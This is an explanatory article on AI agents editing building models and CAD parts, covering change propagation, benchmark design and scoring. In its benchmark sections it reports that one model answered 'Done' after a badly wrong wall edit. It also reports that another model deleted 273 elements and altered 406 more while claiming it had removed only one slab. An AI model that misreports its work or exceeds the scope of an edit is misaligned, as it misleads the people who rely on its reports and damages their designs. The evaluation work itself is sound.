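# AI edits that are correct locally but break an interdependent design

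## How a correct local edit can break the rest of a design

The elements of a building model, CAD part, spreadsheet or codebase constrain one another. An AI agent, meaning a language model that acts through software tools, can therefore make exactly the change someone asked for and leave the rest of the design inconsistent with it.

A wall 5.0 m long separates two rooms, one 4.0 m deep and the other 3.0 m deep, with areas of 20.0 and 15.0 square metres. A client wants the wall moved 0.5 m into the smaller room. This transfers 5.0 × 0.5 = 2.5 square metres to the larger room, leaving areas of 22.5 and 12.5 square metres. The door and its opening in the wall have to move too. The rooms' corridor walls meet at the moving wall, so the larger room's corridor wall has to grow by 0.5 m and the smaller room's has to shrink by the same amount. The model stores each room's boundary as a separate outline,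 and both outlines have to follow the wall's new faces. The area schedule, the table of room sizes, must be updated with the two new areas.

An agent that moves only the wall and its door has done what the client asked, and the result may look fine on screen. A quick check of the schedule can also miss the fault, because the old areas and the correct new ones both add up to 35.0 square metres.

### Which constraints a local check misses

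A design can be described as a set of elements and a set of constraints. A constraint is a condition that two or more elements must satisfy together, and those elements are its scope. For example, the constraint that a door fits its opening has two elements in its scope, while the constraint that the rooms on a floor add up to the floor area may have thirty.

An edit can break a constraint only if it changes at least one element in that constraint's scope. Suppose someone then checks a region R that contains everything the agent edited. The check can settle a constraint c only if the whole scope S(c) lies inside R. Constraints with no element in R are safe, because the edit touched nothing they depend on. What remains is the set of constraints with some elements inside R and some outside it:

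S(c) ∩ R ≠ ∅ and S(c) ⊄ R.

A check of only the edited region R, however careful, will miss violations of constraints that link R to the rest of the design. Suppose an edit moves a wall, and R consists of the wall, its opening and its door. "The opening lies within the wall" and "the door fits the opening" both pass. But "the corridor wall reaches the moved wall" and "the room's outline follows the wall's face" also involve parts outside R, so the check doesn't cover them.

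The schedule, by contrast, must list the area inside each room's outline, and this constraint does not involve the wall. The schedule therefore agrees with the outlines while they are still wrong, and an entry becomes wrong once the agent corrects the matching outline. Each repair is also an edit, with constraints linking the parts it changes to parts outside it, so widening the region to include only the immediate neighbours may not be enough. Dam and Ghose (2014), in *Towards rational and minimal change propagation in model evolution*, call the first edit the primary change and the repairs secondary changes, and treat the process as a search through successive states of the model.

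They also point out that there are usually many ways to repair an inconsistency. If someone deletes a door, for example, the hole in the wall may stay as an open passage or disappear with the door. Both results are consistent, so which one is right depends only on the request or a convention behind it.

### The four artifacts and how an agent edits them

"Artifact" here means the thing being edited. A building model stores walls, doors, rooms and storeys as typed elements with relationships between them, often in Industry Foundation Classes (IFC), an open format that many design programs can read. A CAD model describes a mechanical part through dimensions, sketches and operations such as extruding or drilling, and an assembly adds the conditions that hold parts together. A workbook is a spreadsheet file with cells that hold values or formulas, and the charts and tables that use them. A codebase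 is source files with their tests and configuration.

The language model works on all of these through a harness, the software that gives it tools, runs its actions and returns the results as text. Coding agents mostly work in a loop, as *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes. The agent searches the files for a keyword, opens the matching passages, revises its idea of where the problem lies and searches again. In *Learning to Edit IFC Building Models* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), models wrote short Python programs to inspect or change a building file, for up to 20 rounds. They could use ready-made functions to shift an element or stretch the end of a wall, but they still had to decide which dependent elements to edit, which wall ends to move and in which direction.

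In both settings, the model works from the parts of the artifact it has requested. If none of its queries has returned the corridor wall, it has little reason to consider that wall. What it requests also depends partly on chance. Lin and colleagues observed that two runs of the same agent on the same task can open different files and produce different patches.

### Kinds of dependency

A dependent is an element that must be changed, or at least checked, when another element changes. Some dependents are easy to find, but others leave no trace in the file.

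**Explicit dependencies** are links that the artifact records, such as a formula that refers to cell B4, a function call, or the IFC relationship between an opening and the wall it cuts. Software can follow these links, though a plain text search often misses them. In an example from Lin and colleagues, changing a single timeout value in a configuration file may affect a database connection pool, a circuit breaker (code that cuts off calls to a failing service) and a load balancer, each in a different module.

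Even when a file links an element to a wall, moving the wall may not move the element. Many IFC exports store an opening's position relative to its wall, so the opening moves with it. The face of a room or the end of a joined wall has its own geometry and stays where it was until the agent edits it. Some exports also omit relationships. Zhang and colleagues use the relationships in each file to determine which dependents must be updated, so the same wall move requires the agent to update the rooms in one project but not in another.

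**Derived data**, such as the area schedule, are stored results of calculations on other elements, and they go stale if they aren't recalculated when the inputs change. A spreadsheet formula normally recalculates, but a total pasted in as a plain number does not. The editing functions that Zhang and colleagues supplied do not recompute an element's stored quantities, and their checkers do not compare those quantities, so an agent could pass every check with an old floor area still in the file. Duplicated data cause a similar problem. *Early detection of ripple propagation in evolving software systems* (Turver, 1993) recounts work from 1985 on programs that keep two copies of the same data and update them through separate procedures. The copies have to agree, but the code contains no direct link between them.

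**Shared parts** are single definitions used in several places. Two walls in an IFC file may refer to the same stored point, and an agent that moves the point for one wall distorts the other. The functions in the study by Zhang and colleagues avoid this by copying shared pieces before changing them. But copying is the wrong remedy when the sharing is deliberate. If forty windows use one window type and the client wants all of them taller, one edit to the type would change them all, while giving each window its own copy would require forty edits.

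**Unwritten assumptions** are the hardest to catch because nothing in the artifact records them. *Predictability of Change in Engineering* (Eckert, Clarkson and Earl, 2005) describes a diesel engine company that tried to replace a metal temperature sensor with a cheaper plastic one. The plastic sensor would have passed a complete check of its dimensions, but the metal body had also been earthing a neighbouring component. Everyone had forgotten this until the prototype engine failed.

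### What can go wrong, and what tests catch

Propagation means updating every dependent element that must change as a result of an edit. Preservation means leaving everything outside the edit's permitted scope unchanged. An agent under-edits when it makes the requested change but misses some dependents, for example by leaving the corridor wall half a metre short. It over-edits when it changes elements that the request neither named nor required, for example by renumbering the rooms.

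An agent that changes as little as possible will tend to miss dependents, while one that looks for everything related to the wall will tend to change too much. The engineering literature has called the balance between the two "patching" since Eastman and colleagues proposed the term in 1997. *Using digital twins for managing change in complex projects* (2024) summarises a patch as a change that is as local as possible while keeping the whole design consistent.

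A regression is something that worked before an edit and fails after it. Both under-editing and over-editing can cause one. Programmers look for regressions with automated tests, which evaluations of coding agents sort into two groups. Fail-to-pass tests fail before the edit and must pass afterwards, which shows that the agent made the requested change. Pass-to-pass tests pass before the edit and must still pass afterwards. If the task is to fix a program that rejects 29 February, a test with that date is fail-to-pass, and tests with dates that already worked are pass-to-pass. Pass-to-pass tests cover only the behaviour that someone thought to test, so an edit can break an unwritten assumption without failing any of them.

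Building models rarely come with such tests. Zhang and colleagues wrote four checks instead: that the file is still valid after the edit, that the requested change is there, that the listed dependents have changed to match, and that nothing else has changed. The strict success score counts an edit only if it passes all four.

### Why average scores mislead

Suppose an edit has 12 dependents and an agent handles each of them correctly 95% of the time. Its average score per dependent is 95%, which sounds close to finished. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 12 come out right is

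0.95¹² ≈ 0.54.

Nearly half of the edits leave at least one fault. For 95% of edits to leave none, the agent would have to handle each dependent part correctly about 99.6% of the time.

Errors in different dependents are often not independent, since one cause can spoil several together. An agent that never looks for joined walls misses all of them, and a wrong room outline produces a wrong area even if the agent recalculates the schedule correctly. If the agent updates each of 12 dependents correctly 95% of the time, the share of fully correct edits could be anywhere from 40%, if no two errors ever fall in the same edit, to 95%, if all 12 dependents always fail together. The share is about 54% if errors are independent and higher if they cluster.

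The results of Zhang and colleagues suggest that failures cluster in this way. One model they tested, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, passed the four checks at rates of 96.0%, 68.3%, 80.4% and 96.4%. If the failures were independent, its strict success rate would have been about 51%, but the measured rate was 61%. A likely reason is that an edit the model never completed fails both the check on the request and the check on dependents.

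Clustering doesn't make the average reliable, though. An agent that correctly updates 11 of the 12 dependents but always misses the area schedule averages 92% and never delivers a consistent design. Strict success is more informative for someone who has to use the model afterwards, while the average is mainly useful for finding which dependents the agent misses.

### Change propagation before AI agents

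Software researchers were writing about this problem by the early 1970s. In 1972, Haney complained that the effort needed to change a large system was grossly underestimated, and proposed a table of probabilities that a change in one module would force a change in another. Turver, who reviews this history, faults the method for treating every modification to a module as equally disruptive. In 1978, Yau and colleagues described the ripple effect, by which "changes to one program area may be felt in other program areas". Turver separates direct impacts, the items that a change request mentions, from indirect impacts, the other items that need work to stay consistent with them.

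Small edits were no safer than large ones. Turver cites a study in which earlier changes had introduced more than half of the errors. Turver also cites Gerald Weinberg's private list of the world's most expensive program errors, where each of the top three came from changing one digit in a previously correct program. Nobody applied the usual change controls to those edits because they looked too small to need them.

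*Methodology for Software Maintenance* (Yau, 1984), a report for the US Air Force, sets out a remedy in four steps: find the code that must change, change it, analyse the ripple effects, and retest. The analysis aimed to flag every block of the program that a change might affect. Yau thought that for this to be practical, programmers would have to be able to limit the tracing based on their own understanding of the system.

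Engineering design researchers began studying how changes spread in earnest in the late 1990s, according to *Concepts of change propagation analysis in engineering design* (Brahma and Wynn, 2023). Much of the early evidence came from helicopters. *Predicting change propagation in complex design* (2001) studied redesign at GKN Westland Helicopters and modelled the risk of propagation from how likely a change is to spread and how much it would matter if it did. Westland could not, at a reasonable cost, fully divide its EH101 helicopter into modules that would stop changes from spreading, according to Cambridge Advanced Modeller's *Change prediction for an EH101 helicopter*. Balance and vibration tie a helicopter's systems together, and its designers also have to keep the weight to a minimum.

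This research added the idea of a margin, which Haney's table lacked. *Change and customisation in complex engineering domains* (2004) found that changes become troublesome when they exceed the tolerance margins of individual parameters and so spread from one system to another. A design can absorb a small change but pass on a larger one of the same type. If the smaller room in the example had to keep at least 12 square metres, moving the wall by 0.5 m would leave it at 12.5 and cause no further trouble. Moving it by 0.7 m would leave only 11.5, and someone would have to rethink the layout. *Unpleasant surprises in the design of complex products*, based on cases from an aerospace and an automotive company, adds that changes also tend to spread when they encroach on design constraints or when engineers' tools and processes for managing changes have shortcomings.

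The largest set of records comes from *Change propagation analysis in complex technical systems*, which covers 41,500 change requests over eight years in the design of one sensor system. The study mapped the requests to 46 areas of the system and placed each area on a scale from absorbing change to multiplying it. Change activity peaked late in the programme, driven by rework that engineers found was needed when they integrated the subsystems and tested them together. This roughly matches the argument from scope, since constraints that cross the boundary between two teams' work are finally tested at integration.

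Human designers do not understand the whole design in detail either. Eckert and colleagues report that a helicopter's deputy chief engineers, who should have the best overview in their team, understand between 50% and 70% of the helicopter in detail. Even with better software, the CAD users in *It's a Complete Haystack* (2025) lacked a clear picture of how their project's documents related to one another and had trouble working out what a change would affect.

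## Editing building models

An IFC file stores a hole in a wall as a separate element. *IfcOpeningElement*, published by buildingSMART, the organisation that maintains the format, describes one relationship between the opening and the wall it cuts, and another between the opening and the door or window that fills it. The door in the earlier example is therefore not directly linked to its wall. If an agent deletes only the door, the hole remains in the wall.

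### What follows a moved wall

Whether a door and its opening move with their wall depends on how the file stores their positions. Under buildingSMART's *IfcLocalPlacement*, an element's position can be relative to another element, so that the two move together when that other element is moved, or absolute in the project's coordinates. The IFC documentation recommends that an opening's position be relative to its wall. Not every export follows this recommendation, and where an opening's position is absolute, the agent has to move the opening and the door in separate steps.

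Moving a door can also leave its hole behind. buildingSMART's *IfcRelVoidsElement* describes a hole as the result of software subtracting the opening's shape from a solid wall. But the IFC format also allows a wall whose stored shape already includes the hole, with the opening's shape kept for reference. If a client wants the door half a metre further along such a wall and an agent moves only the door and its opening, the visible hole stays where it was.

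When a wall moves, the room's outline stays where it was, and a second shape may also need correcting. buildingSMART's *IfcRelSpaceBoundary* links one room to one element that encloses it, and may include a surface showing where the two meet. Zhang and colleagues point out that this surface is positioned relative to the room, so it doesn't move with the wall.

The file records which two walls meet at a joint and how. In a T-shaped joint, according to buildingSMART's *IfcConnectionTypeEnum*, one wall starts somewhere along the path of the other. The file doesn't have to record exactly where they touch. *IfcRelConnectsElements*, in the copy of the documentation hosted by the US National Institute of Building Sciences, explains that when that location is missing, the connection is only logical, and the program that opens the file has to work out where the elements touch. The file can therefore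 still list two walls as connected when there is a half-metre gap between them.

| Dependent | Link in the file | When an agent moves the wall |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | Relationship to the wall | Follows if its position refers to the wall; otherwise the agent must move it |
| Door or window | Relationship to the opening | Follows if its position refers to the opening or the wall; otherwise the agent must move it |
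| Room outline | Space boundary | Stays put; the agent must move the face that touched the wall |
| Boundary surface | Part of the space boundary | Stays put; the agent must move it |
| Joined wall | Connection | Stays put; the agent must lengthen or shorten the end that touched |

Many files lack the links in the lower half of the table. Zhang and colleagues drew their test tasks from 13 real projects. Six of the files record neither space boundaries nor wall connections, and two more record connections only. In those eight projects, an agent has to use the geometry to work out which rooms a wall encloses.

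### Comparing an edit with a finished model

Nithyanantham, Kujat and colleagues (2026), in *BIM-Edit*, gave seven language models 324 edits to make. The tasks are split equally between creating, updating and deleting an element, which can be a wall, slab, room, door, window or column. Half the tasks use realistic buildings averaging about 615 elements, and the other half use small scenes with about 21. The language models inspected and changed the files by writing Python code, with a limit of 20 rounds.

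The benchmark, released in June 2026, words every edit in three ways. A direct instruction gives the element's ID and the details of the edit. A spatial instruction describes where the element is, such as the wall on the right after entering a room. A topological instruction identifies the element by its relationships, such as the wall that bounds two given rooms.

For each edit, a person prepared the finished building model. The scorer compares the model's changes with that person's changes and ignores the rest of the building, which would otherwise swamp the result. It produces three scores between 0 and 1. The geometry score samples points on the surfaces of the edited elements in both versions and takes the median distance d between them:

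geometry = exp(−5d / D),

where D is the diagonal of a box around both sets of points. The semantics score averages two things, whether each element has the right type and what share of its relevant properties match. The topology score is

topology = 0.3 × F₁(elements) + 0.7 × F₁(relationships).

F₁ is a standard measure that falls when the agent misses a change in the reference or makes one the reference lacks.

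An edit counts as solved only if all three scores reach 98%. For geometry, d can be at most about 0.4% of D, or 2 cm for a diagonal of 5 m. If the reference changes ten relationships and the agent gets only nine right, the topology score is about 96% even if everything else is correct, so the edit fails.

Gemini 3.0 Flash had the best overall score, averaging 49.48 out of 100 across geometry (68.87), semantics (41.81) and topology (37.77). It fully solved 1.5% of the tasks. Qwen 3.6 Plus had the second-best average but fully solved the most tasks, 11 of 324 (3.4%). Building size made little difference to most models, probably because they queried the file through code without having to read all of it.

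In one run that Nithyanantham and colleagues describe in detail, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to lengthen a wall to 10.852 m. It correctly updated the wall's profile, the centre of that profile and the end of the wall's axis. It scored full marks for geometry and semantics but 0.47 for topology, because it had not revisited the wall's connections to its neighbours.

The average can also hide a serious fault. When asked to make a wall 0.24 m thick, GPT-5.4 Pro changed the wrong side of the wall's rectangular profile, cutting it from 4.45 m to 0.24 m. GPT-5.4 Pro began its closing message with "Done", and the edit still averaged 0.70, with full marks for topology. Zhang and colleagues found another case among the published results, in which GPT-5.4 Pro left a wall unchanged and received 0.81. For updates, the scorer compares the element's final state with the reference, so an unchanged element may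 already be close to the intended result. This may partly explain why updates have the highest averages in the benchmark.

Direct instructions often list the relationships that the edit affects. For example, one request to delete a wall names the three walls connected to it, the three rooms it bounds and its two openings. Telling models about these relationships helps, but not by much. The average topology score across the seven models was 46.3 for direct instructions and 39.4 for the other two kinds together. The best model on direct tasks, DeepSeek V3.2, solved 5.56% of them.

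### Creating and deleting elements

Much of the same team published a second benchmark, *BIBIMBAP*, in July 2026 (Kujat, Nithyanantham and colleagues, 2026). It sets 100 tasks in small files that contain only what each task needs. The tasks are 15 creations, 15 updates, 15 deletions and 55 questions about the building, so the overall score depends more on answering than on editing. A script checks each result, and the score is the share of checks that pass. For a new door, the script checks that the door exists, that it is in the right place, that it is the right size and that the model's integrity is intact, which here requires an opening that cuts the wall and holds the door.

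Integrity was the hardest criterion for all six models. The best model overall, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 50.2%. It reached 81.1% on creation, 61.5% on updates and 18.9% on deletion. Kujat and colleagues attribute many of the failed deletions to integrity errors, such as removing a door but leaving its opening in the wall.

The scoring exaggerates the gap between creation and deletion. Each creation gets four checks, so a model that always fails the integrity check but passes the rest scores 75%. Each deletion gets only two checks, whether the element is gone and whether integrity is intact, so the same model would score 50%.

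But 18.9% is well below 50%. If each deletion earns zero, half or full marks, at least 62% of the attempts must have earned zero. Leftover openings cannot explain those zeros unless some scripts withhold the credit for removing an element when integrity fails. More likely, the model often removed the wrong element or none. Smaller models did better on deletion. GPT-5 Mini scored 43.3%, although it scored only 25.0% overall. The benchmark has 15 deletion tasks, so each is worth almost seven percentage points.

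At least one later model scores higher. Zhang and colleagues ran Kimi K3, an open-weight model released in mid-2026, on the same 100 tasks. It scored 62.9% overall, with 91.7% on creation and 36.7% on deletion, and the order of difficulty stayed the same.

### Stating what must change and what may change

A single finished model cannot show which other results would have been acceptable. Zhang and colleagues therefore wrote a specification for each of the 1,990 tasks in IfcEditBench, the test set they released in November 2026. The specification has four parts:

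σ = (T, A, ι, Δ).

T is the set of elements the instruction is about, A is the set of elements that may change, ι is the intended change with its measurements, and Δ lists the dependents, each with a rule it must satisfy. The agent receives only the instruction.

In one task, the agent must move a wall in a dental clinic by 0.75 m. T contains the wall. A contains the wall, its opening, the room it bounds and two walls joined to it. The intent is a shift of 0.75 m in the stated direction, within 2 cm. Under Δ, the opening must move by the same amount and stay in the wall, and the room's face and boundary surface must meet the wall in its new position. The agent may adjust the two joined walls or leave them alone, because they are in A but not in Δ.

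Automatic checkers run the four checks described earlier (validity, intent, dependency and preservation) on the files from before and after the edit. The validity checker ignores errors that were already in the file and confirms that software can still build the shapes of the edited elements. It also looks for loops in the hierarchy of parts, because one model had placed a storey inside itself. The intent and dependency checkers test the result against ι and Δ. For a joined wall, the dependency rule measures the gap between the two walls, so a recorded connection does not pass if the walls do not meet.

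The preservation checker compares every element and relationship in the two files. It fails the edit if any element outside A changed, apart from new elements that a creation task calls for. It also fails the edit if the agent added or removed a relationship between two elements that the task does not involve, such as a joint two rooms away. Any sequence of operations that passes all four checks is acceptable.

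### How success falls as more elements have to follow

IfcEditBench sorts its tasks into four tiers by what else must change to match the edited element. The table shows strict success rates for four models that used the same tools and had no special training for the task.

| Tier | What the task involves | Tasks | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.5-27B | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
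| 0 | One element's properties, or a question | 281 | 85.8% | 80.4% | 76.5% | 92.5% |
| 1 | Openings, doors and windows follow; most creations and deletions | 1,509 | 62.0% | 68.2% | 60.6% | 89.3% |
| 2 | Rooms and their boundary surfaces also follow a moved wall | 100 | 13.0% | 38.0% | 25.0% | 74.0% |
| 3 | Joined walls also stay joined to a moved wall | 100 | 27.0% | 60.0% | 27.0% | 70.0% |

The first three models solved between 76.5% and 85.8% of the tasks in tier 0, but only 13.0% to 38.0% in tier 2. Kimi K3 fell from 92.5% to 74.0%. Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, fell from 42.0% to 1.0%.

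The real drop is probably larger. The benchmark contains 200 questions that call for no edit, and all of them appear to be in tier 0. Without them, 81 edits remain. The first three models solved between 84% and 95% of these, and Kimi K3 solved all of them.

The models also had help that a client would be unlikely to give. The instruction for the dental clinic states that the openings must move with the wall and stay in it, that the room and its boundary must follow, and that nothing else may change. A model that failed this task had been told which kinds of dependents to update, but it still had to find them in the file, choose the right face or end of each, and move it in the right direction.

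Three of the four models did better in tier 3 than in tier 2. Of the 100 tasks in tier 3, 37 come from a house in Munich whose file has wall connections but no space boundaries, so the joined walls have to be adjusted to match the edit but the rooms do not. One possible explanation is that rooms are harder to correct than wall connections, since each room needs separate corrections to its outline and its boundary surface.

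Instructions that combine several edits were also hard for all four models, which solved between 27.1% and 74.1% of them. Each model's score on these was well below its overall score.

### Edits that the models never made

In the pass rates given earlier, DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed on intent far more often than on preservation. This doesn't necessarily show that models are careful when they fail to do what the instruction asks, because an agent that does nothing passes preservation automatically.

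Qwen3.5-9B, for example, had the best preservation rate of the five models, 97.7%, but by far the worst intent rate, 19.5%. On 70.3% of all tasks, it should have edited something but changed nothing. Excluding those tasks and the 200 questions leaves about a fifth of the benchmark, where it did edit the file. Roughly 12% of those edits altered something they shouldn't have, compared with about 4% for Kimi K3. Qwen3.5-9B was therefore less careful than Kimi K3 when it did edit, despite its higher raw preservation score.

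Unfinished work also explains most of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's intent failures. The model used up its 20 rounds on a fifth of all tasks, and in about seven in ten of the intent failures, the file was unchanged. Zhang and colleagues call this under-editing, but it differs from making the requested change and missing some dependents. Their dependency score has a similar weakness. Qwen3.5-9B passed that check on 56.7% of tasks while hardly editing anything, because many tasks have no dependents or only ones that must stay unchanged.

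The low scores in tier 2 could therefore come from both walls that moved without their rooms and walls that never moved. The published pass rates for each checker cover the whole benchmark, so they don't separate the two. Gemma 4 31B's results are the clearest evidence that missed dependents contribute to the low scores. It left the file unchanged on only 2.7% of tasks and rarely ran out of rounds, yet its success rate in tier 2 was less than half its rate in tier 0.

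### Why one benchmark reports 3.4% and another 88%

Kimi K3 solved 88.0% of IfcEditBench under strict scoring, while no model solved more than 3.4% of BIM-Edit. Differences between the models tested explain only a small part of this gap, since the same model, Gemma 4 31B, solved 68.0% of IfcEditBench and 0.9% of BIM-Edit.

The largest difference is probably in what counts as correct. BIM-Edit compares each result with one finished model, including the properties and relationships its author chose, while IfcEditBench accepts any file that satisfies the specification. Nithyanantham and colleagues acknowledge that BIM-Edit's approach can penalise a valid alternative. In one of their examples, Claude Sonnet 4.6 moved a window and its opening by one metre in the y direction, as instructed, but scored zero on all three measures because the window was somewhere else in the reference. The reference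 may be wrong, or Claude may have used the wall's y direction instead of the building's, which is an easy mistake when positions are defined relative to other elements.

In BIM-Edit, the models had to write all their own code using a general IFC library, while IfcEditBench also provides 28 ready-made functions. One of them lists a wall's openings, joined walls and adjoining rooms in a single call. When Zhang and colleagues replaced their own tools with each of two published sets of IFC tools, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score dropped from 61.1% to 39.4% with one set and 13.6% with the other. Other conditions also changed, including how the software ran the model, so the tools may not explain the whole drop.

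IfcEditBench has the easier mix of tasks. A tenth of its tasks are questions, while BIM-Edit has none, and about three quarters name the element directly, compared with a third in BIM-Edit. Only 200 of its 1,990 tasks are in the two highest tiers. Tier 1 edits can also pass with known inconsistencies, so an 88% success rate doesn't mean that 88% of the edited buildings are consistent. For example, an agent can move a wall without moving the adjoining rooms, because the tier 1 specification allows the rooms to change but doesn't require it.

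The way BIM-Edit scores deletions may lower its figure further. By the benchmark's definition, a deletion gets full marks for semantics when the right element is gone. But when Zhang and colleagues reconstructed the scorer from published results, the version that fitted best gave successful deletions zero for semantics. If the original scorer works that way, no deletion can count as solved. The 11 solved tasks would then all come from the remaining 216, and the best rate on those would be about 5%, compared with 3.4% overall. This is only a suspicion, because the reconstruction has an average error of about 9 points per deletion. It is consistent with one case in which GPT-5.4 Pro deleted a room and a practitioner accepted the result, but the official score was 0.67.

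Similar differences explain why creation is the hardest operation in BIM-Edit and the easiest in BIBIMBAP. A new wall in BIM-Edit may need a storey, two connections, two space boundaries and properties that match the reference. If the new element doesn't overlap the reference element enough for the scorer to pair them, the scorer gives it no marks for semantics. Creations in BIBIMBAP are mostly simple elements with stated dimensions, and a model can earn three of the four marks for a new door without getting its relationships right. In IfcEditBench, no operation is consistently the hardest. Kimi K3 solved 89.9% of creations, 88.1% of updates and 88.5% of deletions, while Gemma 4 31B did much better on deletions than on creations or updates. These results don't support a general claim that models are good at adding elements and bad at removing them, or the reverse.

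### How a practitioner judged the edits

Zhang and colleagues trained a small model on the same four checks, then asked one building-modelling practitioner to review 30 of its edits from IfcEditBench. Half had passed the checks and half had failed. The practitioner saw views from before and after each edit and a list of the changes, but not the check results.

The practitioner could not judge nine of the edits, usually because the views did not show a thickness, width or height needed to judge them. The practitioner agreed with the checkers on 19 of the other 21, accepting nine of the ten edits that had passed and rejecting ten of the eleven that had failed.

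This is encouraging, but it provides little evidence about dependents. In five of the ten rejected edits, the model had changed nothing, a failure that is easy to spot. Of the ten passing edits that the practitioner could judge, only one was a wall move in tier 2 or 3.

In one of the two disagreements, the model had moved a wall in the Munich house and adjusted a basement room that touched it. The file had no space boundaries, so the specification did not list the room as a dependent, and the preservation checker failed the edit. The practitioner looked at the wall, the window, the joined walls and the room, and found them all consistent. The model had therefore failed the task for updating a room whose connection to the wall was not recorded in the file. The other disagreement was over which wall an instruction meant by "the wall on your right".

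In another edit from the review, the model was asked to delete one slab but removed 273 elements and altered 406 others, because elements in the file shared pieces of geometry. In its closing message, the model reported that it had removed only the slab. Both the checkers and the practitioner rejected the edit.

### Services, structure and building rules

All three benchmarks mostly cover the architect's part of a building. Nithyanantham and colleagues say that BIM-Edit leaves out heating, plumbing and electrical services, detailed structural systems, furniture, and coordination between disciplines. In a real project, the wall in the earlier example might contain a pipe or support a beam, and the people responsible for the pipe or beam may keep it in a separate file.

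The four checkers in IfcEditBench do not test for structural soundness, compliance with building regulations, or collisions between elements. An agent could narrow a corridor below the width required for an escape route and still pass all four. BIBIMBAP does test for collisions, but its files contain few elements that a new one could hit.

BIBIMBAP also does not check whether an updated element keeps its other properties. Kujat and colleagues note that an update still counts as correct if the AI model deletes an element and recreates it in the right place. A fire-rated wall could lose its rating this way.

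## Editing CAD parts and assemblies

Unlike a wall in an IFC file, which stays where it is until someone moves it, a parametric CAD part contains instructions for updating its shape. When an engineer changes one dimension, the software recomputes the rest of the shape, which saves an agent much of the work of propagating changes. But those instructions can contain a fault that isn't visible in the shape, because two parts with identical shapes can respond differently to the same change.

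### How a parametric part updates

Most parts begin as a sketch, a flat drawing made of lines, arcs and circles. Dimensions set the sizes of these shapes, and geometric constraints set relations that must hold at any size, such as two lines being perpendicular or two circles sharing a centre. A program called a solver finds positions for the shapes that satisfy the dimensions and constraints.

Features then turn the sketch into a solid and modify it. One feature might extrude the outline into a plate, another might cut a slot, and a third might round an edge (a fillet). The ordered list of features is the part's history. When a dimension changes, the software solves the sketch again and replays the history, with each feature using the geometry that earlier ones produced. Engineers call this regenerating or rebuilding the part.

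For example, a plate might be 100 mm wide, 60 mm deep and 10 mm thick, with two bolt holes 10 mm in diameter. The hole centres are 30 mm and 70 mm from the left edge, so the pair is centred on the plate. The holes must stay 40 mm apart to match those in another part. If a client wants the plate to be 120 mm wide, the centres should move to 40 mm and 80 mm to keep the pair centred.

The plate has width w, and its hole centres are at distances x₁ and x₂ from the left edge. Fixing x₁ and x₂ takes two independent equations, and several pairs of equations describe the same 100 mm plate.

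| Constraints on the holes | Centres at w = 100 | Centres at w = 120 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 30 and x₂ = 70 | 30, 70 | 30, 70 | Right spacing, but 10 mm off-centre |
| x₁ = 30 and w − x₂ = 30 | 30, 70 | 30, 90 | Centred, but 60 mm apart |
| x₂ − x₁ = 40 and x₁ + x₂ = w | 30, 70 | 40, 80 | Correct |

All three plates look the same before the edit and rebuild without an error after it. Changing the width from 100 to 120 fulfils the request each time, but only the third plate is right. An agent could fix the first plate by typing in new hole positions, but the holes would be off-centre again the next time someone changed the width, so it would be better to replace the constraints.

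With only one of the two equations, the sketch is under-constrained, and the solver can put the holes in more than one place. A third equation over-constrains it. For example, an engineer might specify a left margin of 30 mm, a spacing of 40 mm and a right margin of 30 mm on a part 100 mm wide. These dimensions add up to the width, so one of them is redundant. If the width is then changed to 120 mm, the constraints conflict and the edit fails.

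*ReliCAD* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes an editing agent that skips a new constraint if it would over-constrain the sketch and the current shape already satisfies it. This prevents needless failures, but it makes the result depend on the order in which constraints are added. If the two margins came first and the spacing last, the agent would skip the spacing and produce the second plate in the table.

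### When a feature loses the edge it refers to

The file format that Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) created for *HistCAD* uses a stored point to identify the edge that a fillet rounds, and this point stays at the same coordinates during an edit. Suppose the plate has a fillet on one of its right-hand corners. When the plate grows to 120 mm, the corner moves 20 mm away from the stored point, so the software can no longer find the edge and the fillet fails.

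Other CAD programs identify edges by number. Cutting a new slot can change the numbering, and an existing fillet may then round a different edge without any error message. CAD developers call this the topological naming problem.

*LLM4CAD-Editor* (Sun and Sha, 2026) names each piece of geometry after the feature that created it, such as the top cap of the first revolve (a solid made by rotating a sketch around an axis). In the paper's example, the chamfer on the revolve's top face stays intact when the revolve's angle changes, because the name still refers to the right face.

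A language model, Qwen3-32B, was trained to edit scripts written this way. The edited scripts produced a working CAD model 96.3% of the time when the instructions gave exact values, and 90.9% of the time when they described only a goal, such as easier assembly. About a third of the edits in the dataset remove or add an operation together with every later operation that refers to it. These edits require propagation, but the published scores combine them with simple changes to a number.

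In a separate comparison, 82.5% of the edited scripts worked, compared with 58.4% of those in CadQuery, a Python library that often selects edges by position. This doesn't show how much the names helped, because the model that edited the CadQuery scripts had no special training and the two sets of parts differed.

Names would not keep the plate's holes centred either, because the operations that Sun and Sha list give sketch points fixed coordinates and include no geometric constraints. An agent that widened the plate would also have to move the holes.

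### Testing whether a part still updates correctly

Dong and colleagues measured how much sketch constraints matter when a part's dimension is changed. In each of 500 parts from academic collections and 500 from industrial CAD files, they chose one dimension to shorten by 10–30% or lengthen by 11–43%. They made the same edit to two versions of each part, which started with the same shape. One version had all its original constraints, while the edited sketch in the other had only the constraints that join the ends of lines and arcs.

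| Outcome | Academic, all constraints | Academic, stripped sketch | Industrial, all constraints | Industrial, stripped sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the new dimension and rebuilt | 99.6% | 100.0% | 79.2% | 82.4% |
| Also preserved the rest of the sketch | 99.6% | 53.0% | 79.2% | 36.6% |

Someone who checked only the requested dimension and whether the part rebuilt would have accepted every stripped academic part, although nearly half had lost a relation or changed another dimension. Averages obscure the problem here too, because 91.7% of the individual checks on these parts' relations and dimensions passed.

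About a fifth of the industrial edits failed even with all the original constraints. Dong and colleagues had already confirmed that each part's edited sketch could be solved correctly, so the failures began in the features that used it. The stored points may be partly responsible, in which case a CAD program with more robust references would fail less often. The academic parts use only extrusions, and most have no steps after the edited sketch, which probably explains why they almost always rebuilt successfully.

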